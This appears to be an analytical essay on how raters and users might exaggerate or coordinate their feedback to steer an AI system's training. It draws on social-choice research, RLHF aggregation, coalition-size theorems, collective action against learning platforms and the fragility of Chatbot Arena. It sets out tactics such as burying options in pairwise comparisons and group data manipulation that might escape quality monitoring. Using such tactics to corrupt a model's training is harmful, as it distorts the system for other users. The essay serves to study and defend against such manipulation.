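Barnett puts this into a formula for elections. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins, and d the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. The total benefit at stake is b × N. The expected benefit of voting instead of staying home is half of b × N × d, because making or breaking a tie is worth only half a victory. If d is at least 1/N, this is at least b/2, however large the country. Barnett concludes that a public-spirited person should vote whenever b is more than twice what voting costs her. If one US candidate would spend tax revenue 5% more efficiently than the other, b is about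 $500.

Gelman and colleagues make the same case, drawing on earlier work by Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan. They compare a vote to a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning a better life for hundreds of millions of people. They accept that the reasoning fails in states such as New York and Texas, where the chance is closer to 1 in a billion.

Barnett and Gelman were defending turnout, but their reasoning applies equally well to exaggeration. Suppose the user believes that each hundredth of the scale toward caution is worth $1 to every one of a million users, perhaps because bold medical answers get people hurt. The gains from reporting 0 instead of 0.3 are then:

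| People who report | Shift in the average | Gain to her alone | Gain to a million users, as she sees it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 0.0075 | 75 cents | $750,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 3 cents | $30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.003 cents | $30 |

The most public-spirited raters can therefore have the strongest reason to misreport. They are most tempted when few people report and many use the result, as with InstructGPT, which used 40 contractors.

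The figures in the last column depend on her being right about what is good for other people. If half the users prefer a bold assistant, a more cautious version makes them worse off, and the true total may be close to zero. She might also consider that the other reports are evidence of what those users want. Someone who cares this much about strangers may also be more uncomfortable than most about deceiving the people who asked for her opinion. But such doubts are unlikely to trouble a committed campaigner.

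### Strategy-proofness in the large

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) turns negligible influence into a formal test for market designers. The test relaxes ordinary strategyproofness in two ways. First, honesty has to be only approximately the best policy. For any small margin you choose, the possible gain from lying must fall below it once there are enough participants. Second, honesty has to be a good policy only on average, given what a participant can expect the others to do, rather than in every possible situation. The test assumes the participant expects the others to report independently and with the same probabilities.

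The test can distinguish between two ways of auctioning thousands of identical items. In the first, each winner pays her own bid. A buyer gains by bidding less than an item is worth to her, however many rivals she has, so this auction fails. In the second, all winners pay the same market price. A single bid hardly affects that price, so a buyer gains almost nothing by bidding low, and this auction passes.

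The mean also passes the test. One person's lie moves it by at most 1/n, so a self-interested person's gain from lying falls below any given margin as n grows. But the mean gives people less reason to be honest than the market-price auction does. In the auction, an honest bid still determines whether a buyer gets an item she wants at that price. Everyone who shares an AI gets the same model, so as more people report, the benefit of an honest report shrinks along with the benefit of a false one, and each person has almost no reason to prefer either. The mean can therefore pass the test even if nearly everyone exaggerates.

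The test also guarantees nothing for a pool as small as 40, and it doesn't cover a person whose stakes grow with the number of users. The public-spirited user's expected gain is $30 whether a million or a billion people use and rate the assistant, so it never falls below a margin of, say, $1. The test doesn't cover coalitions either, because it considers one person's lie at a time and assumes that the others report independently. A user who has just read a post urging thousands of people to rate bold answers "terrible" has good reason to expect that they won't.

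## Checking whether the aggregation rule rewards exaggeration

Suppose a million users report how bold the assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer sets it to the average. Of these users, 70% want 0.6 and the other 30% want 0.2. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. This is too cautious for the larger group and too bold for the smaller one, so people in the larger group gain by reporting more than 0.6, and people in the smaller group by reporting less than 0.2.

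None of them can move the average by more than a millionth, but 700,000 people with the same incentive can move it a long way without coordinating. If a quarter of each group reports the extreme at its end of the scale, the average rises to 0.535. If half of each group does, it rises to 0.59. The larger group's exaggeration outweighs the smaller group's because the larger group has more members and each of them has more room to exaggerate (0.4 of the scale, against 0.2).

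The number of people reporting hardly affects which report is best. Anyone whose ideal is above the average she expects does best by reporting 1, and anyone whose ideal is below it does best by reporting 0, whether 40 people report or a million.

### Where exaggeration ends

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, worked out what happens under the mean if everyone reports strategically. In their model each person has an ideal b and likes the result less the further it is from b. She also has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. Let S be the amount that everyone else's reports contribute to the average, which is also the result if she reports 0. Her best report is then:

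- 0, if b is below S;
- 1, if b is above S by more than w;
- (b − S) / w, if b is in between, which makes the result exactly b.

In a pool of 40, each rater's weight w is 0.025. If the others contribute 0.45 to the result, a rater whose ideal is 0.46 can get exactly that by reporting 0.4. A rater whose ideal is 0.6 does best by reporting 1, which still brings the result only to 0.475. A moderate report is best only for people whose ideals fall within a band as wide as their own weight. With a million users, the band is so narrow that usually almost nobody's ideal falls within it.

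An equilibrium is a set of reports from which no one can gain by changing only her own. Renault and Trannoy show that the result is the same in every equilibrium, and they give a formula for it. Rank people from the highest ideal to the lowest. Let W₁ be the weight of the first person, W₂ the combined weight of the first two, and so on. Then

equilibrium result = median of b₁, …, bₙ, W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁.

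An earlier paper, *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003), has an example with four equally weighted people whose ideals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The cumulative weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the median of all seven numbers is 0.5. The two people with higher ideals report 1 and the other two report 0, so the average is 0.5. Honest reports would also have averaged 0.5, so the exaggerations cancel in this example.

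In a large population with equal weights, the formula simplifies, and the result equals the share of people who want more than the result. People who want more report 1, people who want less report 0, and the average of those reports is the share of ones. If the larger group's ideals range evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of all being 0.6, the equilibrium result is about 0.544, because 54.4% of people want more than that.

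When many people have exactly the same ideal, the result can settle on it. In the original example, it settles on 0.60. The smaller group reports 0, and the larger group's reports average about 0.86, which happens if, for instance, six out of seven of its members report 1 and the rest report 0.

| 70% want 0.6, 30% want 0.2 | 40 raters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most that one report can move the average | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
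| Average of honest reports | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average in equilibrium | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Median of honest reports | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People reach the equilibrium only if they can predict the result fairly well. If everyone expects 0.48 and reports an extreme of the scale, the average is 0.70, which is bolder than anyone wants. They don't need to know one another's ideals, though. In *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (2005), Renault and Trannoy assume that people know only how likely different ideals are, and the result in a large population still approaches the same equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no coalition can change its reports in a way that benefits all its members.

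### How far the average can move

Renault and Trannoy's limits on the distortion follow from the simpler formula. Let y be the equilibrium result and μ the average of people's true ideals. A share y of people have ideals of at least y, so μ is at least y². The other people have ideals of at most y, and nobody's ideal is above 1, so μ is at most y + y(1 − y). Solving for y gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

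If the average ideal is 0.5, the result must be between about 0.29 and 0.71, so exaggeration can move it by at most 0.21. Renault and Trannoy give 0.21 as the maximum for any average ideal, but their formula allows slightly more. Suppose half the users want 0 and half want 0.5. The average ideal is 0.25, but the second group reports 1 and gets a result of 0.5, a distortion of 0.25.

That example also shows that exaggeration favors people whose ideals are nearer the middle of the scale, because people near an end have little room to exaggerate. If most users want great caution about drug doses and a minority wants moderate boldness, averaging gives the minority extra pull. One remedy is to limit the reports people can make. Spain and Italy do something similar when they let taxpayers direct only a small part of their income tax to a church. If the highest permitted report in the example were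 0.5, the result would be 0.25 again. But to choose the right limit, a developer would need to know roughly where people's ideals lie, which is what the reports were meant to establish.

A similar problem arises when people score several options and the one with the most points wins. Núñez and Laslier (2014) found in *Preference intensity representation* that, in large elections, two such rules are strategically equivalent if their most extreme ballots are the same apart from scale. For example, scoring each option from 0 to 10 is equivalent to approving or rejecting each one, because strategic voters would use only the 0 and the 10. The equivalence doesn't hold in small electorates, so it applies better to a million users than to 40 raters.

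### Using the median instead

When users' ideals lie along one line, a developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median report. Suppose a user wants more boldness than the median. If she exaggerates by reporting 1, her report is still above the median, so the median doesn't move. If she reports a value below the median, she can only move it further from her ideal. A user whose ideal is the median already has what she wants.

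When the number of reports is even, as in all three hypothetical processes, the developer might average the two middle reports. The people who made those reports can then gain by exaggerating. The developer can avoid this small problem by always taking the lower of the two.

In the 70/30 example, the median is 0.60, the same as the average after everyone exaggerates. A developer might have chosen the mean to give the smaller group some influence, but in equilibrium the mean gives that group no more influence than the median would.

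Taking the average does better than taking the median in polarized populations. If 51% want 1 and 49% want 0, the median is 1, while the average is 0.51, and nobody can distort it because the honest reports are already at the ends of the scale. More generally, when the average ideal is 0.5, the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas the average report stays between 0.29 and 0.71 even if everyone is strategic. These ranges only show what could happen, and in some populations the median is closer to the average ideal. Renault and Trannoy also describe a population in which 60% have ideals spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40% all want 0.4. The average ideal is 0.28, the median is about 0.33, and the strategic average is 0.40.

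Medians are also harder to use when people divide up something limited. Suppose three people decide how an assistant should split a 100-word answer among explanation, warnings and sources. Each wants 50 words for two of these parts and none for the third, and each leaves out a different part. The median for each part is 50 words, so the total is 150. The developer could scale each part down to 33 words, but scaling can again let people gain by misreporting.

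### Exaggeration in the laboratory and on campus

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an early experiment on whether people exaggerate when their votes are averaged. They assigned participants preferences about the amount of a public good and set the amount to the average vote. Renault and Trannoy describe the result as between the honest and fully strategic outcomes, without strong misrepresentation.

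*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) found much more exaggeration. In the experiment, 120 people, mostly students, worked in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the result came to it. Twelve groups used the mean, and the other twelve used a normalized median, which takes the median for each project and scales the results to add up to 100. For each set of ideals, participants played five rounds knowing only their own ideal, and later three rounds knowing everyone's.

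Under the mean, fewer than 6% of votes were honest, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. When participants knew only their own ideals, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. About 36% of votes matched the predicted equilibrium vote exactly, and nearly half came close to it. Participants did worse when the best strategy wasn't to put everything on their favorite project. Most quickly saw that honest voting wasn't their best strategy, but many didn't find the one that was.

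Under the normalized median, more votes were honest, but still only 19%. About 60% of votes would have been best responses if everyone else had been honest. Many people whose votes couldn't change the result misreported anyway, and some wrote that they had tried to irritate the others. In two of the four sets of ideals, one participant could have gained by misreporting, but no participant ever found a way to do it. For example, a person whose ideal was 20, 20 and 60 could have got exactly that by voting for 35, 35 and 30 while the others were honest.

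Participants earned more under the normalized median, averaging 39.3 points per round against 33.3 under the mean. Puppe and Rollmann had chosen ideals for which the main equilibrium gave the same result under both rules, so the difference came from how people actually behaved. Their payment scheme may have helped the median, because payments rose steeply near a person's ideal and medians are more likely to land exactly on someone's ideal. But results under the median were also closer to people's ideals in total distance, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

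Outside the laboratory, the same researchers found hardly any exaggeration. For *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 people from a university's pool of experiment participants to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a garden. Each group of 17 had 100 euros to give. Of the 140 people who voted, 74 did so under the mean and 66 under the median. Only five of the 74 said they had voted untruthfully, compared with six of the 66, who had less to gain by it.

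People may not admit to exaggerating, but their votes support what they said. If people had exaggerated under the mean, more of their votes should have been at the extremes than under the median. But the votes under the two rules did not differ significantly, though the samples were small enough that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

The negligibility argument can't explain this honesty. On average only about five people voted in each group, so under the mean each vote could shift about 20 of the 100 euros. Other explanations are possible. The voters weren't paid according to the result, they voted only once, and many may have thought of the vote as a donation rather than a game. A person rating an AI assistant for free is in some ways more like these voters than like the laboratory participants. But she has a personal interest in the result, and she can rate again next week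 after seeing how little the assistant has changed.

A developer could copy the design of the campus study to find out whether its own users exaggerate. It would tell a random half of them that it will use the mean of their reports and the other half that it will use the median, then compare what the two groups report. If the users told about the mean give many more extreme reports, people are responding to the rule.

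### Which feedback processes record intensity

People can exaggerate the strength of their preferences only if the developer records that strength. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers using standard RLHF mostly collect comparisons, which don't record how much better one answer is than the other. They also often convert rankings of several answers into pairwise comparisons. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings record only approval or disapproval, although a user can still press thumbs-down on an answer she finds acceptable.

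OpenAI's 2025 consultation recorded intensity on a scale from −10 to 10. With 17 people rating a criterion, a participant who enters −10 instead of −2 lowers the average by almost half a point. Some preference datasets also contain numerical ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in two RLHF datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The strategic shift from 0.48 to 0.60 would be 12 points on that scale, so inconsistent answers can distort an average about as much as exaggeration does.

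The incentive to exaggerate also depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If a user rates one answer 80 and another 60, and the developer keeps only which one she preferred, she gains nothing by changing the 60 to 0.

But ignoring how strongly people feel can hurt a minority with a strong need. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but the information is extremely valuable to the few who need a grant. Comparisons record only that most users prefer answers without it, so training makes the assistant mention grants less. Fitting the model to numerical ratings would let the minority's stronger need count if users rated honestly, but it would also reward people who pretend to have strong needs. Siththaranjan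 and colleagues warn that catering to users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Misreporting through comparisons

Comparisons still give raters a way to misreport when there are three or more possible answers, because pooled comparisons act like a Borda count. When the developer fits the scoring model as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score also ranks them by how often they win.

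This is exactly true only if the developer has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen answers to a prompt and the model can give each answer any score. Real scoring models have to generalize across prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks two answers in the wrong order even though every rater agrees on the order.

Suppose 100 raters compare three ways of answering a risky medical question. All of them like *refuse* least. Sixty prefer *caution* to *bold*, and forty prefer *bold* to *caution*. If they are all honest, *caution* has the highest average win rate. The forty can give *bold* the highest rate instead by marking *refuse* as better than *caution*, while still answering honestly when they compare *bold* with *caution*. This tactic is known in voting theory as burying.

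| Average win rate | Everyone honest | The 40 bury *caution* | Both sides bury |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Caution* | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| *Bold* | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| *Refuse* | 0% | 20% | 50% |

If only the forty do this, *bold* wins. If the sixty respond by marking *refuse* as better than *bold*, *caution* wins again, but *refuse* now comes second, although everyone likes it least.

Many developers reduce the comparisons of each pair of answers to a single majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the scores then rank answers by how many of these contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, burying no longer helps the forty, since *caution* still beats both other answers by 60 to 40, but the Copeland rule isn't strategyproof in general. Keeping only the majority verdict also means the developer can't tell a 51% majority from a 99% one.

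### When raters can change only the direction of a choice

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) proves that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof under certain conditions. In the paper's model, the assistant repeatedly chooses between two answers, and each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features of the chosen answer, such as its length or caution. The trained assistant then satisfies each person, on average, exactly as much as a lottery would. For each choice, the lottery randomly picks one of the raters who labeled it and follows that rater's label.

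A rater gains nothing by giving a false label in such a lottery. If her label is drawn, it decides the choice, so a false one gives her the answer she likes less. Her label counts the same however strongly she feels or claims to feel.

The result holds only if raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Real raters waver when two answers are about equally good, so someone with a weak preference for caution might choose it 60% of the time and someone with a strong preference 95% of the time. How often they choose caution then reflects how strongly they prefer it, and the person with the weak preference can exaggerate by choosing it every time. Perfectly consistent raters can't exaggerate this way because they already choose their preferred answer every time. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, the single labeler who could ruin a model was working with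 noisy labels.

Two further conditions are harder to meet. Raters must see the same mix of choices that the assistant faces in use, and the model must be able to represent everything raters care about. If the model can't represent caution about cooking separately from caution about medicine, raters can again gain by lying about one to influence the other.

Burying *caution* helped the forty raters in the Borda example because the assistant used only the highest-scoring answer, so it never gave the refusals they had voted for. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies to the lottery. Under the lottery, the same false labels make the assistant refuse more often and answer with caution less often, while *bold* appears just as often as before. The raters prefer *caution* to *refuse*, so burying leaves them worse off.

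Real training falls between these cases. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the chance of an answer after training is proportional to its chance before training multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. If one answer scores half a point more than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by 1.6 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 10. As β grows, the process becomes more like an election with a single winner, and raters may gain more by marking down an answer they don't dislike.

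## Estimating how large a coordinated group must be

Suppose a million users vote for either the cautious or the bold behavior as if by tossing fair coins, and 1,000 other people agree to all vote the same way. To estimate the group's influence, count each cautious vote as +1 and each bold vote as −1, so that the sum is the margin in favor of caution. Each coin-toss vote has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add up. The margin among n such voters therefore has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n, which is 1,000 for a million voters.

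A group of 1,000 decides the vote whenever the margin among everyone else is under 1,000, because whichever side the group joins then wins. That margin closely follows a normal curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The group therefore decides about 68% of such votes, the share within one standard deviation. A group of 2,000 decides about 95%, the share within two, and one person alone decides about 1 in 1,250.

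| Fair-coin votes | 40 raters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra votes that decide about 68% | 6 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Extra votes that decide about 95% | 13 | 63 | 2,000 |
| The smaller group, relative to the pool | 15% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

A larger pool requires a larger coordinated group, but that group is a much smaller share of the pool. If real users' reports were like independent coin flips, the coalition reply would easily hold, because a coordinated group of one in every thousand users could usually get the result it wanted.

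With only two options, the group gets its power from people who would otherwise not have voted, and lying doesn't help it. Voting theorists have mostly studied votes with three or more options, where lying can help, and they find the same square root.

### Votes with three or more options

Slinko, in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?*, put a ceiling on what k voters can do. The model assumes that voters are independent and that each is equally likely to hold any ranking of the options. It covers scoring rules such as Borda count, in which a higher rank always earns more points. The proof goes roughly like this:

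1. If k voters change their ballots, no option's score moves by more than k times the points for a first place. They can therefore change the winner only if two options' scores differ by at most twice that amount.
2. Any one exact difference between two scores is rare. Its probability is at most a constant divided by √n.
3. The number of differences that k voters could overcome grows in proportion to k. Adding up their probabilities gives at most a constant times k/√n.

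This shows that groups much smaller than √n rarely matter, but a ceiling can't show that larger groups do.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, studied groups on both sides of the √n threshold. A group below it can almost never change the result of a large vote if voters are independent and a little unpredictable, even if different voters lean different ways. For groups above it, they assume that all the honest voters draw their rankings from the same distribution. A group much larger than √n, but still a tiny share of the electorate, can then almost always choose the winner, but only from the options that tie for the highest expected score. If there is only one such option, it almost always wins, whatever the group does.

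In both papers, a group counts as powerful if it can change the result, but a coalition of volunteers must also prefer the new result. Suppose a million users vote on the three ways of handling risky medical questions. *Answer* gets 333,800 votes, *caution* 333,300 and *refuse* 332,900. If 501 people who voted for *refuse* vote for *caution* instead, *caution* wins. Only 251 *answer* voters would have to switch to *caution*, because each switch would also take a vote from the leader, but they don't want their favorite to lose.

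Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, calculated the likely size of the smallest willing coalition if every ranking is equally likely. When the option with the most first-choice votes wins, the coalition is about as large as the gap between the top two options, as in the example. For three options and n voters, their formulas give an average size of about 0.49√n under this rule and 0.85√n under Borda count, or about 490 and 850 people out of a million.

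They found a different pattern when each voter vetoes one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. With three options, no willing coalition of any size can change the result in about half of such elections. People who want the runner-up to win already aren't vetoing it, so they can only move their vetoes between the other two options. If the runner-up has more than a third of all vetoes, the other two share less than two thirds, so one of them will always have fewer than the runner-up. This advantage becomes very slight with six or more options.

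Pritchard and Wilson assume that the other voters don't respond. When both sides buried each other's favorite in the earlier Borda example, *caution* won anyway, so a coalition large enough to win against honest voters may fail against an organized opponent.

What happens right at the threshold? Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of size c√n and proved that their chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. They make four assumptions:

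- the number of options is fixed;
- the rule treats all voters equally;
- votes are independent draws from one distribution in which every ranking is possible;
- every option keeps a real chance of winning, however many people vote.

The smooth rise also requires a voting rule from a broad class that includes most familiar ones. A rule outside that class can let a single voter elect any option she likes, however large the electorate. For example, the organizers could number the options, add up the numbers of everyone's favorites, divide the total by the number of options and use the remainder to pick the winner.

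The theorem also gives a value of c large enough to guarantee success, but it is too large to have much practical use. For three options, with all rankings and all winners equally likely, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of being able to elect any option only when c is at least about 464. That corresponds to a coordinated group of 464,000 people in a population of a million. In a population of 1,000, the group would need more than 14,000 people, which is impossible.

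Xia found that a coalition's chance of changing the winner grows in proportion to its size divided by √n. Earlier researchers had proved that the chance could grow no faster than this, but for most rules the best proven lower bound for a single voter was proportional to 1/n^67, which is practically zero even for a small committee. Xia also found that making the last-placed option win is much harder. With three options, a group a tenth the size of √n has a chance on the order of a tenth of changing the winner, but only on the order of a hundredth of making the last-placed option win under Borda count.

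### Some coalition, or a particular one

Xia's figure is the chance that a suitable coalition exists somewhere among the voters. A developer is more likely to worry about a particular group, such as the members of an online forum. Mossel and colleagues treat the two probabilities separately. Both depend on the group's size divided by √n, but a particular group's chance of success can't exceed that of the best group of the same size chosen with hindsight.

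In the example with the 500-vote gap, suppose half of those who voted for *refuse* prefer *caution* to *answer*. About 166,000 people could then usefully switch to *caution*, and any 501 of them would be enough. But if the forum's members have the same mix of opinions as everyone else, only about a sixth of them could usefully switch. The forum would need about 3,000 members to include 501 such voters, and it would have to persuade all 501 to switch. As Bachrach, Elkind and Faliszewski point out in *Coalitional Voting Manipulation*, models of this kind take the coalition as given and ignore how it forms.

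Simulations give a better idea than the theorems of how large a particular group must be. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, simulated veto elections with three options, in which n people had already voted and a coalition of m more tried to elect its favorite. Votes had randomly chosen weights. The coalition's chance of success was close to

1 − ⅔ × e^(−m/√n).

With no coalition, the favorite wins one time in three. This rises to about 75% when m equals √n and 91% when m is 2√n. Changing the range of the weights made no visible difference.

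*An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) tested single transferable voting, a rule thought to be harder to manipulate. This rule repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first-choice votes and moves its supporters' ballots to their next choices, until one option has a majority. Walsh had all the members of a coalition cast the same ballot in support of a randomly chosen option. Coalitions of about √n members succeeded about half the time. The transition was again smooth and did not get sharper in larger elections.

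These elections had as many options as honest voters, at most 128 of each. With 128 honest voters, each option had one first-choice vote on average, so a coalition casting 11 identical ballots had a large influence. If the same voters chose among only three behaviors, each option would average about 43 first-choice votes. Feedback on open-ended questions may be closer to the elections studied, because people who ask for different things rarely support the same answer unless someone organizes them.

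### When the threshold is a share of the pool

The square root comes from assuming that the honest voters are almost evenly split. Suppose instead that the bold behavior leads the cautious one by 55% to 45%:

| To overturn a 55–45 result | 40 raters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Voters who must switch sides | 3 | 51 | 50,001 |
| New voters who must join the losing side | 5 | 101 | 100,001 |

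A group of 2,000 would decide 95% of fair-coin votes among a million users, but it is now useless. Changing the result requires just over 5% of the pool to switch sides, however large the pool is.

Which threshold applies depends on whether the expected lead is larger than the random spread. If one side's expected lead is a share d of the vote among n voters, the lead is dn votes and the spread is about √n, so the lead is larger once n exceeds 1/d². A ten-point lead exceeds the random spread in pools of more than 100 people, and a one-point lead does so in pools of more than 10,000. Among 40 raters, an expected lead of ten points is four votes, less than the typical random swing of about six. Among a million users, the square-root threshold applies only if the expected lead is less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

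Hardly anyone can forecast opinion that precisely. If support for caution is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, its margin among a million voters is equally likely to be anywhere from −200,000 to 200,000. A group of 1,000 then has a 0.5% chance of being pivotal, which is 1,000 times one person's chance. A group would need about 136,000 people to have a 68% chance. If margins near a tie are about equally likely, a group's influence is roughly one person's influence multiplied by the group's size.

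Slinko later proved a similar result for three or more options in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*. The model treats every possible tally (how many voters hold each ranking) as equally likely, rather than every individual ballot. Close results are much rarer in this model, and the chance that k of n voters can change the winner is at most a constant times k/n. A coalition must therefore be a sizable share of the population to have a fair chance of changing the winner. Slinko also cites exact results for three options when coalitions can be any size. A coalition willing and able to change the winner exists in only 7/24 of tallies when the option with the most first-choice votes wins, and in about half under Borda count.

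Neither model describes real opinion well. Xia quotes a judgment that both "are poor proxies of political electorates" and uses a more flexible model. In it, the analyst lists the distributions that voters' opinions might follow, then assumes the combination most favorable to the coalition. Except where influence is impossible or exponentially unlikely for a coalition of any size, the chance of success follows one of two patterns. If some combination would produce a tie on average, the chance levels off once the coalition reaches a size proportional to √n. If every combination gives some option a clear lead, the chance stays exponentially small until the coalition is a certain share of the electorate, then rises sharply.

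Xia's earlier paper, *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?*, considers votes drawn independently from a single distribution. In a large enough election with n voters, the number of votes someone must change to get a given result is almost certainly zero, proportional to √n, proportional to n, or infinite, meaning that no number would be enough. But the theorem doesn't give a minimum size for the election, so it may not apply to 40 raters.

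All of these results treat honest votes as independent, but the votes of people who share an assistant may not be, because they read the same news and some accounts may be bots. Xia represents this dependence with an imaginary adversary who can alter a fixed share of the votes after everyone has voted. If opinion could be evenly split, then with any fixed share, however small, the chance that one more voter could change the result no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

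If the adversary can switch 1% of the votes among a million users, that is 10,000 votes. Switching them moves the margin by up to 20,000, which is 20 times the margin's standard deviation when each user votes by a fair coin flip. The adversary can therefore bring almost any such vote close enough to a tie that one more person decides it. This is a worst case, because real bots and news stories aren't tuned to produce a tie. Even in this case, a clear majority survives. If the bold behavior leads by 55 to 45, switching 10,000 votes still leaves it ahead by 54 to 46.

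A developer should count the reports on the disputed question rather than the users. In the earlier example of a million ratings, only 300 concerned drug doses. If those split 165 to 135, switching 16 from the larger side to the smaller reverses the majority, and one of the enthusiasts who supplied 50 ratings might be able to do that alone.

### Groups under the mean and the median

Averages have no threshold. If a group makes up a share f of the people who report, and its members change their reports together, the result moves by

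f × (the group's new average report − its honest average report).

Reports lie between 0 and 1, so a group that makes up a fraction f of the pool can move the result by at most f. Suppose the group is 5% of the pool and its members would honestly report 0.3. If they all report 0 instead, the result falls by 0.015, whether they are 2 raters out of 40 or 50,000 users out of a million. If they would honestly report 1 and someone paid them to report 0, the result would fall by the full 0.05.

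Under majority rule, a coordinated group has no effect unless it is large enough to change the winner. Under the mean, each recruit shifts the result by the same small amount. A clear majority is therefore safer from small groups than an average is. But a group of just over 5% can reverse a 55–45 vote, while the same group can move an average by only about 0.05.

Under the median, members who are all on the same side of the result gain nothing by exaggerating together, but they can still move the result by recruiting. Every two recruits move the median one place up the ordered list of reports, and how much this changes the result depends on how closely the reports near the middle are bunched. If 70% of users want exactly 0.6 and 30% want 0.2, the median stays at 0.6 until the recruits who want a higher value outnumber the original users.

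Wojtowicz and colleagues describe pooled training as a lottery in which a group's influence is proportional to its share of the labels. A group that supplies 5% of the labels determines 5% of the assistant's choices. A threshold in group size appears when the developer pushes so hard toward high scores that one answer nearly always wins.

### Groups that act on a learning system

Machine-learning researchers have studied coordinated groups as "algorithmic collective action." *Performative Prediction* (2023) summarizes a theory that Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed that year. In the theory, a share α of a platform's users agree on a strategy for altering their own data. The platform trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered data, and the group succeeds to the extent that the trained system behaves as the group wants. The paper also mentions research on groups that try to get obscure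 musicians heard on streaming services or to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

A learning system can respond differently to each kind of input, so a group can change its answers on one topic without supplying a majority of all the data. Suppose a million ratings include 2,000 about an herbal remedy, and those favor bold answers by 55% to 45%. A system that learned each topic separately would start giving cautious answers about the remedy if 101 of those ratings changed sides. That is about one rating in 10,000, far below the 5% needed to reverse the same lead across all million ratings. Real scoring models generalize between topics, so ratings about other medicines would work against the group, and the group's ratings would have some effect on answers about those medicines.

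According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), altering one playlist has little effect on what a music service recommends, but many listeners who alter theirs together can steer its recommendations. The strategy barely affected the quality of the service, and other users' recommendations stayed largely the same, so a platform that monitors only its overall quality scores might not notice such a campaign. Research on data poisoning also examines how an attacker can affect a trained model by deliberately corrupting a small part of its training data.

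*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that even if a developer makes training robust to any one person's false data, a group may still have a significant influence. It also concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, which is the opposite of what the negligibility argument would suggest. The reason is that the theory fixes the group's share and not its headcount. One percent of a larger platform is more people, and presumably they can pool more data to work out in advance whether their plan will succeed. But if the group stays at 1,000 people while the platform grows, its share shrinks.

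Several groups may also act on the same system. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) introduced a framework for two groups with different goals and found that their sizes matter a great deal. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), each group alters its data in its own way, and the platform trains on the combined result. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adapts this to training sets of limited size, which real groups would face.

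The theory covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An assistant that writes free text is more complicated, and a group that wants "more caution" from the assistant may find it hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

### A ranking that two votes can change

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has ranked AI models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two models and choose the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tested how stable the ranking was. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top.

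In both of the removed votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. The ranking method, which uses the same formula as the scoring models in RLHF, gives such upsets a lot of weight. During fitting, each result pulls a model's score up or down by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the model's predicted chance of winning. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

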